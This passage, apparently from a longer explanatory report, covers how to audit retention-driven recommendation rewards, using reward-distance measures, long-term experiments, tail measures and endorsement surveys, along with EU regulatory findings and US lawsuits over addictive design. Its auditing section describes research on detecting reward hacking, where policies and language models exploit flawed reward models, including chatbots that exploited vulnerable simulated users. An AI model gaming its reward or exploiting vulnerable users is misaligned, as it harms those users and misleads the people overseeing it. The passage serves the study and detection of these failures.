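A distance of 0 means the rewards agree perfectly on those situations, and a distance of 1 means they are opposites. With suitable coverage, a small distance guarantees that the best policy for one reward also does fairly well on the other. A large distance doesn't guarantee a bad result, since in some environments the policy's choices make little difference.

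The result of a reward check depends heavily on which situations it covers. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, that matched the true one except near a single location, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. Its measured distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on records of random movement, which rarely reached that location, and close to zero on records of expert movement. On a mix of the two, the distance was 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, compared with −5.2 for those trained on the true reward.

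The listening app has the same weakness. Its original and repaired rewards differ only after somebody quits, so if the service compares them using records of listeners who came back, the distance is zero, even though one reward ranks quitting best and the other ranks it worst. To show the difference, the records would have to include people who left. Covering every possible situation is also impractical, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that calculating EPIC exactly is feasible only in small environments.

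A more basic limit is that EPIC needs two rewards to compare, so the service can't measure how far its reward is from the true one if nobody can write the true one down. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards produced by different methods or data, on the view that a larger group is more likely to be right. Group size is weak evidence for a retention reward, because rewards based on return gaps, daily visits and renewals may be very similar but all leave out regret.

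It would be better to interview a few hundred listeners in depth, build a detailed reward from their judgements and measure how far the simpler reward differs from it. This would show how much the service loses by using the simpler reward, as long as the interviews captured what listeners would endorse.

### Auditing learned rewards and trial policies

Recent work on auditing mostly concerns rewards that are trained models, like Chai's reward model or Google's predictor of survey answers. Engineers can't read such a reward as a formula, so they have to search for cases where it goes wrong.

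*Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) does this for robots. It compares the reward model's predicted score for an action with a score from carrying it out, both on a scale where higher is better. A case counts as a serious mismatch if the prediction is at least 0.58, the result is at most 0.42 and the two differ by at least 0.20. The researchers then train a separate auditor to recognise such cases, leaving the reward model unchanged. The audiobook service could apply the idea by interviewing listeners who its model confidently predicts will be glad. A policy is most likely to exploit such overestimates, and a random sample of all listeners would contain fewer of these errors.

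*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find replies that exploit a reward model and another to detect them. Honest and exploitative replies can both score highly, so the detector uses the reward model's internal activity as well as its scores. This method could suit a companion chatbot's reward model, but a simple formula like the return-time cost has no internal activity to examine.

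A company can also audit a trial policy trained in simulation before using it on customers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends keeping a full record of the policy's behaviour, separate from the reward, because the reward rises when a policy exploits it. Investigators can use the record to see how the policy earned a high score, and to re-examine old runs when new questions arise.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an auditing agent that reads such records from language models trained to satisfy a list of criteria. The agent looks for a suspicious pattern, finds an early version of the model without it and a later one with it, and narrows the interval between them. This can show when a shortcut first emerged, which comparing only the first and last versions may miss. The method succeeded in three cases and reached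 its limits in a fourth.

The successful cases mostly involved visible shortcuts, such as a repeated word or a fixed template, and the researchers caution that subtler shortcuts may require human help to detect. In the listening app, a recommendation that builds a habit the listener regrets could look exactly like one that introduces her to a book she loves.

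## Checking a deployed policy: experiments, surveys and outside scrutiny

Before the audiobook service releases its free app, its engineers may calculate that the reward favours a late reminder. But they need data from real listeners to learn how many people lose sleep over it, or whether the policy has found some other way to bring listeners back. If the service randomly assigns listeners to the old and new versions, it can measure the total effect of the change even if nobody foresaw how that effect would come about. The test covers only the outcomes the service measures, and only for as long as it runs.

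### Short tests and long ones

Suppose the app earns money when listeners click on advertisements:

revenue = sessions × ads per session × clicks per ad × price per click

Suppose an app has a million sessions a week and shows four ads in each. If listeners click on 1% of ads and each click brings in 50 cents, the app earns $20,000 a week. If the app then shows six ads per session, a one-week test may well show $30,000. Over the following months, listeners learn to ignore the ads, and some open the app less often. If clicks fall to 0.7% of ads and sessions to 900,000, weekly revenue is $18,900, less than before the change.

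Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied how users learn to respond to ads on Google's search pages. In their basic design, one random group sees a different number of ads for several weeks while a control group sees the usual number. Both groups then see the same pages, and any remaining difference in how often they click reflects what users have learned. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, explains why short tests were misleading. Showing more ads raises revenue at first, but the extra ads are worse, so people later look at ads less, click less and come back less. After experiments in 2013, Google halved the number of search ads it showed on mobile devices.

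The researchers also used their long experiments to build a model that predicts lasting effects from early measurements. The model is a surrogate, like the ones at Pinterest and Spotify, but it was built from experiments that changed what users saw. Their summary for other analysts, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, suggests using much of the same method to study how often people visit a website.

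Facebook had a similar experience with notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes the company's data scientists describing a year-long test in which some users received only a few notifications. Usage dropped at first, so a short test would have favoured sending more. Usage then slowly recovered, and by the end of the year people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more. The quoted passage also reports higher satisfaction, but gives no figures for either change.

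Instagram reduced notifications in another way, using a model that estimates how much a notification would change a user's behaviour (Meta, 2022). An earlier model had predicted whether she would click. Someone who opens Instagram every evening anyway may be very likely to click on a notification that changes nothing. By targeting the notifications that changed behaviour, Instagram sent far fewer without any decline in engagement.

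These cases are old, and they concern the volume of ads and notifications more than the behaviour of a policy trained on retention. More recent tests of trained policies also support measuring for longer. Kuaishou's advantage took about 100 days to level off. Pinterest's penalty for abandoned Pins improved the averages at first, but longer measurement showed less active users gradually disengaging.

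A holdout applies the same idea to everything a company releases. In the earlier example, a chatbot company released the best of ten candidates every month. The winners' apparent leads added up to 3.7 percentage points over a year, but half of that was due to chance. If the company had kept a random group of users on the original version all year, it could have measured the real gain directly. It could also have asked both groups how they felt about the product.

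A holdout requires the company to maintain an old version, and the people who use it miss a year of improvements, so urgent safety fixes should still go to everyone. The company must also follow everybody it assigned to either version, including those who leave. Suppose that each group starts with 1,000 listeners, of whom 800 are glad of the time they spend on the app and 200 aren't. If the new version drives away 100 of the unhappy listeners and changes nothing else, a survey of its current listeners will find that 89% are glad, compared with 80% in the holdout, even though the new version made nobody happier.

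### Harm that an average hides

Suppose a new version raises the satisfaction of 99% of listeners by 0.05 points on a ten-point scale and lowers that of the other 1% by 3 points. The average change is

0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 3 = +0.0195

so average satisfaction rises by about 0.02. In an app with ten million listeners, 100,000 people are much less satisfied, and the service records a small success. If the harm takes the form of a compulsive habit, these people may also raise the return rate. A bigger test would only make the service more confident that the average had improved.

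The service can detect the harm if it looks at the right part of the results. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

where d is the difference to detect, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups. The constant 7.85 gives the service an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The table assumes that the service surveys the same people before and after the change, and that their answers shift by chance with a standard deviation of one point.

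| What the service compares | Old version | New version | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change for everybody | 0 | +0.02 | 43,000 |
| Share of people whose score falls by at least two points | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12,000 |
| Average change among a flagged 5% that includes half of those harmed | 0 | −0.26 | 7,000 |
| Average change among those harmed, if the service could identify them | 0 | −3 | 200 |

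The share of people with large falls is a tail measure: it counts extreme results instead of averaging them with the rest. It requires a smaller sample than the average does, and it moves in the right direction. The service doesn't have to know beforehand who is vulnerable, but it does need enough people to respond. If only 2% do, as in Google's survey, it would have to ask 600,000 people in each group to get 12,000 answers. People the service has harmed may also be less willing to reply.

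Flagging people at higher risk considerably reduces the number of answers the service needs, even if the flag misses half of those harmed and most of the people it picks out are fine. If the service can select the flagged listeners in advance, it needs answers from only about 340 of the 7,000. It should define such subgroups by what people did before the test. If it defines "heavy users" by their listening during the test, the new version may have turned some people into heavy users, and the two sets of heavy users will no longer be comparable. It should also choose a short list of subgroups in advance. With forty subgroups and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, about two will look harmed or helped by chance alone, so the service should repeat the test before relying on a surprising result.

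Deciding which customers to flag as vulnerable is difficult. A listener may be vulnerable only for the two weeks after a bereavement, and her listening record might not show it. The product may also create the vulnerability, so there would be no earlier sign of it. Asking everyone about depression or loneliness would be intrusive, and a policy with access to a list of vulnerable customers could exploit them, as the chatbots trained on simulated users did. A service that collects this information for an audit should keep it out of the state that the policy uses.

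Usage records can supply tail measures without a survey. TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* quotes European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 in the EU spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. An average could easily hide a group of that size. But without a comparison group, the figure doesn't show how much of this heavy use TikTok's design caused.

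### Asking whether customers endorse their use

A delayed survey is the simplest check. A month into the test, the service emails a random sample of the people assigned to each version and asks whether they are glad of the time they spent on the app. An email also reaches people who have stopped opening the app. Some people will remember only their most recent evening, and others won't reply. The service can offer those who don't reply a larger payment. If the people who answer only after the larger offer are less happy than those who answered at once, the people who never answer are probably less happy too.

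The answers will also be uninformed unless listeners know what the policy does. Before asking, the service could tell a random half of the sample that the app learns which books and reminders bring people back soonest. If approval is much lower in that half, some of the approval in the other half depended on not knowing this. The explanation needs careful wording, because a sinister description could lower approval by itself.

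Exit interviews reach people that surveys of current listeners miss. A listener who has just deleted the app can explain what she disliked, but she may choose the quickest answer on the list, such as "no time". Others leave contented because they have finished the one series they came for. The service should count each reason as a share of everyone assigned to a version. If it counted only the people who left, older complaints would look less common whenever a version drove away many listeners for a new reason.

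Customers also give some evidence of whether they endorse their use of a product when they choose a daily limit or a version without autoplay or streak counts. How a company offers these options affects how many people use them. TikTok automatically sets a one-hour daily limit for users aged 13 to 17, but the European Commission considers the warnings "easy to dismiss" (Euronews, 2026). A teenager who dismisses a warning may be happy to continue, or a single tap may not be enough to interrupt a habit.

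Randomising the starting version helps to separate preference from inertia. Suppose half of the listeners start with the usual app and half with the plain one, and everyone can switch. If 10% of the first half switch to the plain version and 30% of the second half switch to the usual one, more people prefer the usual app than the plain one. But the other 60% or so would keep whichever version they were given, so their staying with the usual app doesn't show that they approve of it.

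The service can reduce the influence of habit by paying a random sample of users to go without the app for two weeks, then asking whether they want it back. People will accept such an offer, as social media users did when Allcott and his colleagues paid them. But those most attached to the app may refuse, or may keep the habit by switching to a similar app. Two weeks may also be too short to break the habit. A listener can miss the app out of habit, so it is better to ask what she did with the time and whether she would choose to listen as much again.

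### When retention rises and endorsement falls

The service should write its rule for releasing a new version before the test starts, because managers who have already seen retention rise will be tempted to explain away a bad survey. OpenAI launched the HH version of GPT-4o because of positive signals from users, even though some testers were uneasy about it.

One workable rule is to compare the share of people who endorse their use of the service under each version. The service sets the largest fall it would tolerate, say one percentage point, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval is below zero, it blocks the release, however much retention has risen. Otherwise, it releases the new version if the whole interval is above −1 percentage point, and if not, it keeps the test small and collects more answers.

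If 70% of people endorse their use under the old version and the service has 10,000 answers for each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 percentage points.

| Endorsement under the new version | Confidence interval for the difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 68.5% | −2.8 to −0.2 | Block |
| 69.5% | −1.8 to +0.8 | Keep testing |
| 70.5% | −0.8 to +1.8 | Release |

The rule does not let a rise in retention offset a fall in endorsement, because a habit that customers regret could produce both. If a gain in return visits could justify a release, the worst versions might qualify most easily. A company that found this too strict could allow a larger fall in endorsement, but it would then have to state how much lost approval it would accept.

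Overall endorsement is an average and can hide a minority who strongly regret their use, so the service needs a second limit on the share of such people. It should also repeat the survey later. A version that makes people more attached may raise their stated approval by shifting their preferences, and the group that has spent two weeks without the app helps check for this. When the checks disagree, the cautious course is to release the version to few people and keep the holdout.

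### Risk assessment and data access in the EU

A company can run all these checks and keep the results private, but the EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some ways to examine them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their design and algorithms, including serious risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also take measures against the risks. Researchers approved by national regulators can request internal data to study them.

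Nairametrics' *EU rules TikTok's addictive design breaches law, risks 6% global turnover fine* (2026) notes that the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, had already criticised TikTok and Meta for making it hard for researchers to obtain public data. Public data can show what a platform recommends, but researchers would need the company's own A/B test results, broken down by subgroup, to find concentrated harm of the kind described above.

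In its press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026), the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommendations could harm users. It also preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Kuaishou's researchers counted more frequent openings as a success in their live test. A company can therefore be trying to increase a number that a regulator treats as a warning sign, which is a good reason to measure endorsement alongside it.

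The Commission based its view on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks (including at night) and adapting the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson told Computer Weekly (*European Commission*) that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform. According to Nairametrics, TikTok also argued that no single approach to screen time suits everyone and that it already offers several tools for managing use.

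On 10 July, the European Commission made similar findings against Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports that the Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll turned off by default and recommendations to focus less on engagement. Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the case "contestable" and sees the decision as largely strategic and symbolic.

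The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, of 6 November, is the finding most relevant to rewards. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which a user who shows interest in videos about sadness, isolation or body image is shown more of them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express choice to see less of something, so a user who taps "not interested" may find that her feed barely changes.

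The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. It said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

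This finding concerns how the feed ranks videos. It doesn't establish that TikTok trains a policy with a reward for retention, because viewing time can help to rank videos without being a reward in training. If TikTok stopped using viewing time to recommend videos but still selected the version of the algorithm with the most return visits, the pressure towards compulsive use could remain. Regular tests of the algorithm would address this only if they measured something other than use.

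All three findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the Commission's files and reply, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services before making a final decision. That decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The TikTok investigation began in early 2024. A company that updates its feed every few weeks may have replaced the policy many times before a regulator finishes examining it, so investigators need records of old versions and tests.

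### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In the United States, most of the outside pressure has come from lawsuits. In March 2026, after a five-week trial in Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of Kaley, who was 20 and said that her addiction to social media had begun in childhood. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury considered the companies' negligence a substantial factor in the harm to her. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

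Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Jurors were instructed not to base their decision on that content. In early June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, she wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm independently of the content.

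Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would also appeal. Meta says that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and that the lawsuit is an attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. Google called the ruling flawed.

The jury decided that two products were negligently designed and that this had harmed one person. It did not have to decide what reward their recommendation systems were trained on, or whether return visits determined which versions the companies released, since a feed can scroll endlessly without a learned policy. The verdict also does not show how common such harm is. Finding that out would take an experiment and a tail measure, which courts rarely have.

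No second jury in Los Angeles has yet considered the argument. A case due for trial in August ended without one (The Straits Times, *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms*, 2026). Two more teenagers' claims were then due to be heard together, but TikTok and YouTube settled with both before the trial. Meta settled with the second teenager on 30 October, after jury selection had begun, and told The Korea Times in a statement that it would continue to defend itself and stood by its record (*Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Snap settled on 2 November. More than 3,300 related cases are pending in California's state courts.

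So far, settlements have changed more than the verdict has. In August, Meta settled with nearly all the states that had sued it and agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* values the agreement at up to $18 billion over ten years, while *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives $17.1 billion. Of the total, $5 billion depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements. The $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October concerns data privacy, not addictive design, and Meta plans to appeal.

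A settlement can change a product quickly, but it lets the company avoid presenting its internal research to a jury. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes Sarah Gardner, a child safety expert and critic of Snap, who believes Snap settled because it feared what its documents would reveal. The terms are confidential, and a company may also settle to avoid the risk of losing. Google, Meta and TikTok have sued California over a law that would keep potentially "addictive features" from users under 16.
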